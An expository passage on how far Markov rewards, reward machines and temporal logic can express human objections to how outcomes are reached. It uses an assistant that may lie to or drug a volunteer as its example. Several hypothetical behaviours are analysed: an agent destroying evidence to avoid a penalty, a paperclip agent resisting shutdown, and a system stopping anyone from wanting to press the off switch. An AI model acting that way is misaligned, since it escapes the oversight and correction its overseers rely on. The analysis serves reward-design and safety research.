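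Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as a claim about gambles, so it can be tested on people. Without discounting, the axiom means that a person facing two equally likely continuations doesn't care which one the extra step t precedes. For example, two coin flips could decide what the assistant does with a volunteer who would otherwise know the risks.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin | Lie, then ask | Stop |
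| Second coin | Lie, then stop | Ask |

Both coins give an even chance of a lie and an even chance of consent. They differ only in whether the lie and the consent occur together. The axiom requires the volunteer to be indifferent between the coins, but the volunteer clearly prefers the second.

A discount that varies from step to step can express a milder objection. Suppose the volunteer considers consent after a lie void, and therefore worth 0 instead of −1. Nothing after a lie then makes any difference, and setting γ(lie) to 0 expresses this. A fixed discount, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, cannot express even this preference, because consent adds 1 after the truth and would have to add just as much after a lie. A designer could get the same effect as γ(lie) = 0 by ending the episode as soon as the assistant lies.

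### Limits and priorities

People also express objections to process as limits ("be helpful, provided deception stays below a certain level") or priorities ("honesty comes first"). A designer could model these with one reward function for helpfulness and another for deception. Let H and D be a policy's expected returns under the two functions, respectively. Skalse and Abate prove that if a ranking of policies depends only on H and D, a single Markov reward can reproduce it only if a weighted sum such as H − wD does.

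This is because any expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a return that depends only on H and D must be linear in H and D. The theorem extends a result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under certain assumptions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Limits generally fail this test. Consider three policies and a limit of 0.1 on deception.

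| Policy | Deception (D) | Helpfulness (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 5 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 6 |
| Manipulative | 0.2 | 9 |

The flattering policy is within the limit and more helpful than the cautious one, so it should rank higher, which requires 6 − 0.1w > 5, or w < 10. The manipulative policy exceeds the limit, so it should rank below the cautious one, which requires 9 − 0.2w < 5, or w > 20. No weight satisfies both conditions. According to Skalse and Abate, a Markov reward can express a limit only in special cases, such as when every possible policy stays within it or when no policy gets below it.

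Limits on averages also violate independence, the axiom that a preference between two options should not change when both are given the same chance of some other result. Suppose the assistant flips a coin at the start and then follows either the cautious or the manipulative policy. This mixture has an expected deception of 0.1 and an expected helpfulness of 7, so it is within the limit and ranks above the cautious policy, even though the manipulative policy alone ranks below the cautious one. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show the violation.

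Most people who object to deception probably don't want a limit of this kind. An assistant could stay within it by deceiving a few users thoroughly and no one else. An average across users might matter to a company or regulator, but probably not to someone who has just discovered a lie.

Giving honesty strict priority means ranking policies by D alone and using H only to break exact ties. Skalse and Abate show that no single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking either, again with a few exceptions. Whatever the weight on deception, a large enough gain in helpfulness outweighs a small enough increase in deception, whereas strict priority forbids any such exchange. If w is 1,000, for instance, one extra unit of helpfulness outweighs 0.0005 units of deception.

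This failure matters less than the failure for limits. A finite model has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a large enough weight ranks them all correctly. In the table above, any weight over 30 works. The remaining errors involve policies that randomize and differ very slightly in how often they deceive, and few people would care about those comparisons. But for limits, no weight correctly ranks even the three policies in the table.

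*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains the difference between strict priority and limits by which classical axioms each violates. Strict priority violates only continuity, the axiom that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Limits violate both continuity and independence. Strict priority therefore still guarantees, as ordinary rewards do, that some deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state. With a limit, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts.

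Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed. People may well trade off honesty, at least at the margin. Almost anything an assistant says has some chance of misleading someone, and an assistant that gave strict priority to reducing that chance would say very little.

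### Harm that grows with repetition

Some objections grow faster than the number of offences. A person might shrug off one lie, resent a second and stop using the assistant after a third. Suppose the harm is the square of the number of lies, so that one lie does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and three do 9. Leaving discounting aside, a fixed penalty for each lie ranks individual trajectories correctly, because fewer lies are always better. But it goes wrong when chance is involved. It treats one lie for certain as equally bad as an even chance of no lies or two, although the first does 1 unit of harm and the second does 2 on average.

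Skalse and Abate prove that choosing different reward numbers can't fix this. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then

G₁ = b × G₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive constant b. In other words, a designer can stretch a return or shift it, but can't bend it. This rules out the standard formulas that economists use for aversion to risk, as well as the squared harm in this example (if the number of lies is a discounted one).

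The cause is much the same as in the consent example. The third lie adds 5 to the harm and the first adds only 1, so the harm a lie adds depends on how many came before it. Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which even the best action depends on what came before. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it is averse enough to variation, it should choose the opposite of whatever it first received, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward can make this the best policy if the state doesn't record the first number.

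The theorem on stretching and shifting covers every possible sequence of states and actions, including many that a particular environment would never produce. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, a designer can transform the return in any way, because the state reveals everything that came before. Skalse and Abate consider this exception unimportant because writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour elsewhere. They raise a related concern about objections to what could have happened, which fall under what they call modal tasks.

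### How many human objections are inexpressible?

These theorems prove that there are preferences no Markov reward can express, but they don't measure how often human objections are of this kind. Many objections are probably closer to the flat dislike of lies. For example, if a man objects to his sister reading his diary, whatever she does with what she learns, a Markov reward can express his objection by penalizing that act.

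The Zurich experiment on fairness gives some evidence that the other kind is real, too. The median player B paid to punish A for taking 6 points, but did nothing when a dice roll had determined the same move. The scores before B responded were the same in both cases. So if the state records only the two scores, a typical B prefers to punish after A's choice and to do nothing after the dice roll, even though the state is the same. No Markov reward on those scores can express both preferences, which have the same structure as the consent example.

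Human preferences may also violate the four classical axioms. The dispute over betrayal aversion depended partly on the fact that most people don't follow expected utility theory. If their goals don't follow it either, even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express those goals exactly. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can behave irrationally while pursuing a goal they could state rationally. This is a fair point when a designer asks people what they want and gives them time to think, but it is less reassuring when a system has to infer their goals from their behaviour.

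Even when no Markov reward is exactly right, the error may be small. Skalse and Abate leave open how much is lost by approximating an inexpressible task with one. In the consent example, a designer might choose the reward whose returns have the smallest sum of squared errors from the volunteer's four values. The best fit gives 0.5 for the truth, −0.5 for a lie and 0 for both asking and stopping. It correctly favours honesty, but it gives the assistant no reason to ask for consent after telling the truth or to avoid asking after a lie.

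Designers may accept such errors because Markov rewards are easy to compute with. Abel and Ho list several more expressive ways to state a goal, including limits, strict priorities and temporal logic, but point out that expressiveness is only one consideration. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it and which many planning and learning algorithms depend on. A designer who expects the assistant to lie very rarely might reasonably keep the Markov reward even though it ranks two kinds of dishonest conversation in the wrong order.

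## Does recording the history in the state remove the limit?

No Markov reward could capture the volunteer's preference about consent because the model used a single state, m, for two different conversations. The designer could split m into "told the truth" and "lied". With γ at 1, a reward of 1 for asking in the first state, −1 for asking in the second and 0 for everything else would then give exactly the volunteer's values. The split also lets the assistant ask for consent after telling the truth and stop after lying, which it couldn't do when both conversations led to m.

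State augmentation means adding a record of past events to the state. Mathematically, it is mostly right that the impossibility results come from poor descriptions of the world and have little to do with rewards, so a designer who meets an inexpressible preference can describe the state better. In practice, this helps less than one might hope.

### Turning any score into a reward

The argument is strongest when the state contains the whole history. Let f be any function that gives each complete trajectory a score. The reward is 0 at every step before the last one, step T (counting from 0), where it is f divided by γ^T. Discounting multiplies that payment by γ^T, so the return is

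γ^T × (f / γ^T) = f

In the consent example, T is 1. With γ at 0.9, asking after telling the truth gets a reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which discounts to 1 at the start of the conversation. The reward is Markov because the current state now includes everything f depends on. The same method works for harm that grows with the square of the number of lies, and for any other score, as long as the task ends.

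*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and shows that even an ordinary return can store a complete history. The designer chooses the rewards and the discount so that no two trajectories have the same return, then uses a lookup table to give each return a score. For example, let γ be 0.1 and let each of nine possible steps have a different digit from 1 to 9 as its reward. A return of 3.72 then means that the agent took step 3, then step 7, then step 2. The table alone determines the score for each history, and it can give nearly equal returns completely different scores.

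### What the full history costs

Even a tiny environment with 10 states and 4 actions can have up to 10²¹ × 4²⁰, or about 10³³, different 20-step trajectories, because each contains 21 states and 20 actions. A computer that checked a billion trajectories a second would need about 35 million billion years to check them all. Subramani and colleagues describe arbitrary functions of trajectories as generally intractable to optimize.

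Learning also becomes harder because every step lengthens the history, so the agent never returns to a state it has already visited. It has to generalize from similar histories, and the designer can't be sure that it will pick the right similarities.

Nobody could write down a separate score for each of 10³³ histories, so a designer has to write f as a rule. Rules that people can write down usually depend on a few facts about the history, and the state then needs to record only those facts.

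| What the state records, besides the original 10 states | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Whether the assistant has lied | 20 |
| Whether it has told no lies, one, two, or at least three | 40 |
| Ten separate yes-or-no facts | 10,240 |
| Every state and action over 20 steps | about 10³³ |

The single yes-or-no fact is enough for the volunteer. The counter handles the person who minds each lie more than the last, at least for the first three lies, with penalties of 1, 3 and 5. Reward machines are a systematic way to build such memories. They are small automata that process events and store only the information needed to compute the reward.

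The drawback is that the designer has to know in advance which facts matter. A record of lies doesn't help if someone turns out to object to flattery. Recording the full history avoids this problem, which is its main attraction, but only by leaving whoever writes f to choose the relevant facts.

### Limits on averages remain out of reach

State-based reward functions can't express some preferences even when the state records the full history. One example is the limit on average deception, under which the cautious policy was better than the manipulative one but worse than a coin flip between the two. Under any f, the coin flip's value is halfway between the values of the two policies, so it can't be higher than both.

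But the limit applies to the policy as a whole, and no single history contains a policy's average. To express the limit, a designer has to score the entire probability distribution over histories. Subramani and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to calculating several expected returns and combining them with any chosen function. Two returns are enough for this limit, one for helpfulness and one for deception. Expressing every such score can require a separate reward function for each possible transition, or 400 in the tiny environment above.

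### Does the final state already contain the past?

A stronger version of the argument needs no added record, because events leave traces. Evidence of a lie may remain in an email or in the memory of the person who told it, and a drug leaves chemicals in the blood. If the state described the final moment in enough detail, a reward R(s) could penalize these traces and thereby the act. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact position and motion of every particle at the end would determine everything that came before. A ranking of final states could then reproduce any ranking of histories.

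Nobody could use a ranking of states described down to the atom. A simple wish to hear the truth today would become a preference about how trillions of atoms are arranged years from now. In practice, a reward depends on the evidence still available from sensors, files and people. Drugging and deception work partly by removing that evidence from the people who would object. Someone who believes a lie remembers an honest conversation, and a sedative can prevent a memory from forming and then leave the blood within days. A designer could add the person's beliefs and feelings to the state, but would still have to decide whether to count their judgment from before the drug or after it.

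Penalizing traces also gives the agent a reason to destroy them. In the earlier example, honest help that worked half the time returned about 8.2, and drugging returned 9. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 if a final inspection finds evidence of the drug, and destroying the evidence lowers the return by 0.5. Drugging the person and destroying the evidence then returns 8.5, which is still more than honest help. If the system instead detects the drugging when it happens and applies the penalty then, the assistant can't avoid the penalty by destroying evidence later.

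Defenders of the argument point out that the world is full of records and that nobody could secretly alter all of them consistently. This is fairly convincing for embezzlement, which leaves entries in the books of several companies, but much less so for a private conversation between an assistant and one person. If a log is impossible to alter, basing the reward on it is state augmentation.

### The triviality objection

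If the state can include anything, almost any behaviour is optimal under some reward. The earlier construction, which gives a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other, then works even for a policy that depends arbitrarily on the whole history.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to object to the argument that very capable AI systems are likely to pursue goals in dangerous ways because they will act as if they maximize expected utility. He replied that even a creature that only twitches maximizes some utility function over histories, so maximizing utility can't show that a system is likely to pursue goals dangerously. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that the demand for consistency still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. One reason to expect this is that developers usually train systems on results,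 which weeds out behaviour that goes round in circles.

Shah's point applies to process objections regardless of who is right about AI systems. There is a history-based reward that fits a person who hates being drugged, one that fits a person who enjoys it, and one that fits a person who minds it only on certain days. The existence of such a reward does not show that a designer could write it or that a reward learner could infer it from human choices.

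Despite this objection, some claims about memory are still informative. The state needs to record one fact to capture the volunteer's preference, but more than one to capture the preference of the person whose anger grows with each lie. This difference affects how hard a reward is to write and to learn, so asking how much of the history a preference requires is more useful than asking whether the whole history would be enough.

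### Restating moral theories

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about consequentialism. Many people reject it because it seems to permit lying, or even killing, whenever the result is good enough. To consequentialize a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts about right and wrong. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) lists James Dreier and Douglas Portmore among the philosophers who think this is possible for all or nearly all moral theories.

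They rely mainly on a broad definition of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to be everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself. A broken promise is then a bad feature of the outcome, just as "lied" became a feature of the volunteer's state.

For some verdicts, recording the history is not enough, because the reward must also give special weight to the agent's own acts. Suppose Abe can stop two other people from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, but if broken promises are bad, two are presumably worse than one. Consequentializers usually respond by letting the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person, so that Abe gives special weight to his own promises. Similarly, a reward designer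 must choose whether the state counts every lie that anyone tells a patient or only the assistant's own. Counting every lie gives the assistant a reason to tell one lie to prevent two by others, while counting only its own removes that reason.

An absolute ban is harder to express as a reward. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how a consequentializer can restate a ban on lying by having each person assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Rewards are finite numbers, so a designer can't do the same. Recording the complete history in the state doesn't help, because no finite penalty for deception can give honesty strict priority.

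Brown argues that some theories can't be consequentialized. Even if the consequentializer may rank whole possible worlds on any basis, he finds that consequentialism imposes three conditions, each of which some familiar theories violate. One condition is that everybody shares the same ranking, which rules out the solution to Abe's problem. Another is that there are no moral dilemmas. A ranking of a few options always leaves at least one that nothing beats, so it can't match a theory on which every available act is wrong. Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Others would allow circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but numerical rewards can't represent these. A designer loses little by being unable to represent dilemmas, because an agent has to do something even when every option is bad.

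Even where the translation works, philosophers disagree about what it achieves. Portmore hopes to keep the appeal of consequentialism without its unattractive verdicts. Dreier concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same method can turn utilitarianism into a form of Kantianism, by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory for a more practical reason, so that he can use decision theory to apply it to uncertain cases.

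Reward designers are in Lazar's position because they don't need a reward to explain why drugging is wrong, as long as it ranks policies correctly. But the simplest recipe for consequentializing derives its ranking of outcomes from the original theory's verdicts, so it works only for someone who already has those verdicts. The function f has the same requirement. Recording the history lets a reward depend on how an outcome was reached, but the designer still has to find out which histories people object to.

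### Future states and everything else

AI safety researchers have had a related dispute about systems that people can switch off. One proposal is to build systems that, like people, judge plans both by preferences about the state of the world long after the plan is finished and by all other preferences. "Humans will end up in control" concerns only the final state, so a system could satisfy it by seizing power and handing it back later. "Humans will remain in control" also concerns what happens along the way.

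Critics replied that preferences over trajectories are still about consequences, because a trajectory is just a longer series of physical events. They argued that whether a system can be switched off depends on what would happen if someone wanted to do it. Suppose a system gets a high score for every history in which it shuts down if and only if someone presses the switch. It can earn that score by making sure nobody ever wants to press it. The proposer answered that "trajectories" was meant to cover anything a person might care about, and later replaced the term with "other kinds of preferences".

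Part of this dispute is about how broadly to define "consequence". But the two kinds of preference do differ in practice, because a system that cares only about the distant future has no reason to prefer honest means to dishonest ones unless the means affect the result. The critics are also right that scoring the whole trajectory isn't enough if the score leaves out how people came to want what they want.

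### Preferences that depend on length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the idea that an agent should be able to rank every trajectory against every other. A trajectory here is roughly the agent's "life" up to its shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

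The purpose is to stop an agent from resisting shutdown even if it has bad goals. In Thornley's example, an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips can either allow shutdown or resist it. By resisting, it loses one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
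| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, and allowing shutdown is better in both columns. This also requires that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between results it has no preference between, just as someone who likes two flavours of ice cream equally wouldn't pay the seller to choose one.

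No utility function over histories can represent this agent's preferences. Such a function would have to give one paperclip with an early shutdown the same utility as both two and three paperclips with a late shutdown. That would make two and three equally good, but the agent prefers three. The triviality objection doesn't contradict this, because it concerns whether a policy can be optimal, not whether a utility function can represent all of an agent's preferences.

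Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such an agent either. Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomizes, so a fully trained agent may always choose the same length. Thornley proposes giving the agent less reward for repeating a length and preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. State augmentation does the reverse. If the state recorded those choices, the agent could alternate between short and long instead of randomizing. Thornley reports that the method worked well in tests on simple agents.

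The argument covers only cases in which the agent must give something up to resist shutdown, and it addresses only one objection to how outcomes are reached. Helping an unhappy person and drugging them can take equally long, so an agent of this kind might still choose the drug. Thornley notes that the same design could apply wherever people want an agent to have preferences within certain situations but not between them. For instance, an assistant could have preferences about what happens if a volunteer consents, and about what happens if they refuse, but none between consent and refusal. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't give anything up to change the volunteer's answer, but it might still manipulate them if that required no sacrifice.

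## What can reward machines and temporal logic add?

A designer who adds memory to the state by hand has to decide what to record, when to update the record and how it affects the reward. This is manageable for one fact, such as whether the assistant has lied, but easy to get wrong for a dozen. With either of two kinds of notation, the designer can instead write down the objection and let an algorithm work out the memory. A reward machine represents the objection as a small diagram of situations and events. Temporal logic represents it as a formula that is true of some sequences of events and false of others.

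Both build on an idea from *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove argued that people often want to reward behaviour over time rather than the current state. In their scheme, the designer writes statements about the past in a formal language and attaches a number to each. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* (past linear temporal logic) explains that the reward for a sequence of states is the sum of the numbers attached to the statements that are true of it. An algorithm then constructs a larger Markov decision process in which the same reward depends only on the current state.

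Two such statements capture the volunteer's preference about consent, which no Markov reward could express because the truth and a lie led to the same state, m. "The assistant is asking for consent and has corrected any earlier lie" is worth 1. "The assistant is asking for consent and has not corrected an earlier lie" is worth −1.

### How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine, which they first proposed in 2018, as a finite-state automaton with five parts:

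- U, a finite set of machine states, which are separate from the states of the environment
- u₀, the machine state in which it starts
- F, a set of terminal states, in which it stops
- δᵤ, a rule that gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred
- δᵣ, a rule that assigns a reward function to each machine state

The events, such as "lie" and "correct", come from a fixed list. A labelling function L(s, a, s') determines which of them occur in a step. If the machine is in state u when the agent takes action a and moves from s to s', u's reward function determines the agent's reward for that step. The machine then moves to state δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s')).

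In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Arriving at the office earns 0 before the robot has picked up the coffee and 1 afterwards, although the robot is on the same square both times. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

The consent example also needs only two machine states, "clean" and "lied, not corrected". Suppose the assistant can now correct a lie in m, and doing so leaves the volunteer in m and still willing to sign.

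| Machine state | Lie | Correct | Ask for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, move to "lied, not corrected" | 0, stay | 1, end |
| Lied, not corrected | 0, stay | 0, move to "clean" | −1, end |

Stopping earns 0 and ends the conversation in either machine state. With γ at 1, the returns match the volunteer's values. Lying, correcting the lie and then asking returns 1, the same as honesty. If the volunteer thinks a corrected lie still does some damage, the designer can add a third machine state, "lied and corrected", in which consent earns 0.8.

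During training, the agent treats each pair of an environment state and a machine state as a single state. The environment here has three states (the start, m and the end), so there are six pairs, and m becomes two states. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected return in this combined model, called the product, as when the machine runs alongside the environment. The reward is Markov in the product, so standard algorithms work. A reward machine is therefore a form of state augmentation, and the machine states are the only memory it adds.

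The agent has to see the machine state as well as the environment state. For example, the assistant that lied in one in ten conversations was worth 0.9 on average to volunteers if it could stop after each lie. If it sees the machine state, it can instead correct every lie before asking, which raises the average to 1.

Reward machines can also speed up training. Since the training algorithm has access to the machine, it can calculate what each step would have earned in every other machine state and learn from those results too. For instance, when the assistant asks for consent after telling the truth, it earns 1, and the algorithm also learns that the same request would have earned −1 after a lie. The assistant can therefore learn not to ask after a lie without lying to anyone. This works only because, in the model, volunteers in m behave the same way whatever the assistant told them. If people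 who have heard a lie ask different questions, the assistant learns less about dishonest conversations from honest ones.

### What finite memory leaves out

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on which of finitely many patterns the history fits, if regular expressions can describe those patterns. One such pattern is "a lie, then anything except a correction, then a request for consent". For the pupils who objected to inconsistent marking, a machine can give a reward of 1 whenever the teacher marks a pupil in the same way as the previous pupil.

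No reward machine can check the rule "no more lies than corrections" if the number of lies has no limit. Suppose a machine has 100 states, and compare conversations that begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 lies. At least two of these 101 conversations must leave the machine in the same state, say those with 3 lies and 7 lies. If 3 corrections follow in each, the first conversation satisfies the rule and the second doesn't, but the machine is in the same state after both, so it will give the same reward for whatever comes next. The argument works for any finite number of states. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) proposes an extension of reward machines designed for this kind of counting.

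This limit is probably less important than it sounds. If no conversation contains more than 20 lies, 21 machine states are enough to count the uncorrected ones. A more practical problem is that the two-state machine lets one correction cancel any number of lies. To check that the assistant has corrected each of ten particular lies, a machine has to store ten yes-or-no facts, which takes 1,024 states. That number is finite but impractical to draw by hand.

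### Two objections as formulas

Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify how systems should behave, so that they could check whether a system met the specification. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe its use as a goal for reinforcement learning. A formula combines basic statements about a single step, such as "lie", with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→), and with four operators for time:

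- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- G φ: φ is true now and always will be.
- F φ: φ is true now or will be at some point.
- φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true eventually.

A ban on lying is

G ¬lie

The objection to consent after an uncorrected lie is longer:

G (lie → (¬ask W correct))

In words, whenever the assistant lies, it does not ask for consent until it has corrected the lie. W is the "weak until", short for "(φ U ψ) or G φ". With W, the assistant may leave the lie uncorrected if it never asks for consent. The ordinary U requires a correction, so an assistant that lied and then stopped would break the rule, although the volunteer does not object to that.

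LTL describes infinite sequences, so a conversation that ends counts as continuing forever with no further events. The table compares the two formulas with the two-state reward machine.

| Conversation | Ban on lying | Correction rule | Return from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, then ask | True | True | 1 |
| Truth, then stop | True | True | 0 |
| Lie, correct, then ask | False | True | 1 |
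| Lie, then stop | False | True | 0 |
| Lie, then ask | False | False | −1 |

When an LTL formula is the goal, the agent tries to maximize the probability that the formula is true. An assistant can satisfy the correction rule by never asking anyone for consent, which doesn't help the study. The designer could add "and F ask", which requires the assistant to ask at some point. But the combined formula is false both when the assistant stops without asking and when it asks after a lie, although the volunteer considers stopping much better.

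The volunteer's preference has three levels, but a formula can only be true or false. Subramani and colleagues prove that no formula can rank three policies from best to worse if neither the environment nor the policies involve chance. Each policy then produces a single trajectory, and the formula is either true or false of it. The scheme in *Rewarding Behaviors* avoids this problem by attaching a number to each formula and adding up the numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a designer can write a reward in various formal languages and have software translate it into a reward machine. LTL can therefore be a convenient notation for the conditions in a reward even when it is too coarse to express the whole goal.

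### A ban or a price

For all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 ways of stating an objective, Subramani and colleagues proved whether one could express every policy ordering that the other could. Reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) can each express orderings that the other can't. For example, a designer can use LTL to state an absolute ban, whereas a reward machine can only penalize violations.

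Their proof uses a two-state environment where the agent can stay where it is or cross into a state it can never leave. The goal is never to cross. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that lies with a fixed probability at each step and runs forever. In the table, each lie gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99.

| Chance of a lie per step | Chance of no lies in 1,000 steps | Chance of never lying | Expected discounted penalty |
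|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If an assistant has a 0.001 chance of lying at each step, the probability that it has never lied is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, after 1,000 steps. This probability falls below 1% after 5,000 steps and tends to zero. Under the ban, an assistant that lies once in 100,000 steps therefore scores the same as one that lies constantly, and both score far below one that never lies. The discounted penalty shrinks smoothly to 0 as lies become rarer.

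No choice of machine states or penalties changes this. Under discounting, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries less than 0.01% of the total weight, and a small enough chance of lying will rarely matter before then. A tiny change in the policy can therefore change the expected return only slightly. If the penalty for each lie is 1,000 instead of 1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of lying lowers the expected return by 100, but a one-in-a-million chance lowers it by 0.1, so any benefit greater than 0.1 outweighs it.

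The difference can also affect large risks. Suppose an assistant must choose between a 1% chance of telling a lie now and the certainty of telling one 1,000 steps from now. With a penalty of 1 per lie and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.01 for the immediate risk and about 0.00004 for the later lie, so the machine assigns a higher expected return to the option that guarantees a lie. Under the ban, the immediate risk is better because it leaves a 99% chance of never lying. Raising the penalty doesn't help, since it increases both expected penalties in proportion. A γ much closer to 1 would correct this choice, but the same problem would arise with a certain lie even further in the future.

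In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no general method can translate LTL formulas into discounted reward machines for the same environment so that every policy optimal for the machine is also optimal for the formula. The result assumes that the translation can't use the environment's transition probabilities, which designers rarely know.

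The ban may be no closer than discounting to what people want. Someone who says "never lie to me" would probably still prefer an assistant that lies once in 100,000 steps to one that lies all the time, and a ban over an endless future can't express that preference. It also gives no guidance in training if every available policy has some small chance of lying at each step, because they all score 0. But discounting treats a lie as acceptable if it happens late enough, and few people would agree with that.

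The conflict largely disappears when tasks end. If a conversation lasts 1,000 steps, the ban's value is the probability that the assistant never lies in it, which is 99% for the most careful of the imperfect assistants in the table and 37% for the next. A reward machine can reproduce these values exactly by giving a reward of 1 at the end if the assistant has not lied, with γ set to 1. A model in which tasks end is probably better for an assistant that starts afresh with each user. The difference between a ban and a penalty matters more for a system that runs for years without a natural end.

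### Keeping a risk below a threshold

Some objections are beyond both notations. A hospital might require that the chance of misleading a patient stay at or below 1%, and not care how far below. Scoring complete trajectories does not help, for much the same reason that it could not express the limit on average deception. Suppose there are only two possible trajectories, an honest one with score h and a misleading one with score d. A policy that misleads with probability p has the value

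(1 − p)h + pd

The hospital is indifferent between p = 0 and p = 0.01, so h must equal d. But then a policy that misleads every patient is just as good. Subramani and colleagues give the same argument for a threshold of one half.

| Objection | Reward machine | LTL | Any score for trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent is worth 1 after the truth and −1 after a lie, and stopping is worth 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
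| An absolute ban on lying, forever | No | Yes | Yes |
| No more lies than corrections, however many there are | No | No | Yes |
| A risk of at most 1%, and indifference below that | No | No | No |

The third column may look like the best choice, but arbitrary scores for trajectories are generally intractable to optimize.

Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state alone. This leaves out much of the benefit of a reward machine, which is that the agent can act on what happened earlier. They acknowledge that the overall comparison could change for policies with memory, though every result showing that one notation cannot express something another can would still hold. They also note that a reward machine can distinguish between policies with memory that take each step as often as each other. For example, the consent machine distinguishes between the two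 coin flips used earlier to test temporal γ-indifference. It gives an average of −0.5 to the one that combined a lie with consent and 0.5 to the one that kept them apart, as the volunteer would.

### Can an agent learn to obey a formula?

A goal is useful in reinforcement learning only if an agent can learn to achieve it from a limited amount of experience. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. An algorithm meets it if, after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance, the value of its policy is within ε of the best possible value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Some algorithms meet this standard for discounted rewards.

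Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "The assistant does not lie in the next two steps" is finitary, but "the assistant never lies" and the correction rule are not. Alur and colleagues independently prove the same for goals that require an agent to always avoid something.

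A simplified version of Yang and colleagues' example shows why. An assistant can describe a treatment in two ways. One wording never misleads anyone, and the other misleads a patient with probability p each time, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. To satisfy the ban it has to find the safe wording, because the other will mislead someone sooner or later. If nobody has been misled after N trials, the assistant can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. The probability of N trials without an incident is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the overall chance of a wrong choice down to δ, the assistant therefore needs

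N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 trials if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The assistant doesn't know p, so it can never be sure it has done enough trials. The discounted penalty avoids this problem because rare lies have little effect on the total. With a penalty of 1 per lie and γ = 0.99, a risk of one in a million per step reduces the expected return by only 0.0001, so an assistant that overlooks it is still very close to optimal.

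Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms on small environments. In one set of tests, they reduced the probability of the informative event from one in ten to one in a thousand. The number of samples an algorithm needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten rose steeply, as the theorem predicts.

They list several ways to avoid the theorem, each with a drawback. A designer can use a finitary goal, such as honesty for the next 100 steps. An algorithm can report how good a policy it has found, though in the worst case it can report only that the policy may be as bad as possible. If the designer knows the smallest transition probability in the environment, a guarantee is possible again, because p can no longer be arbitrarily small.

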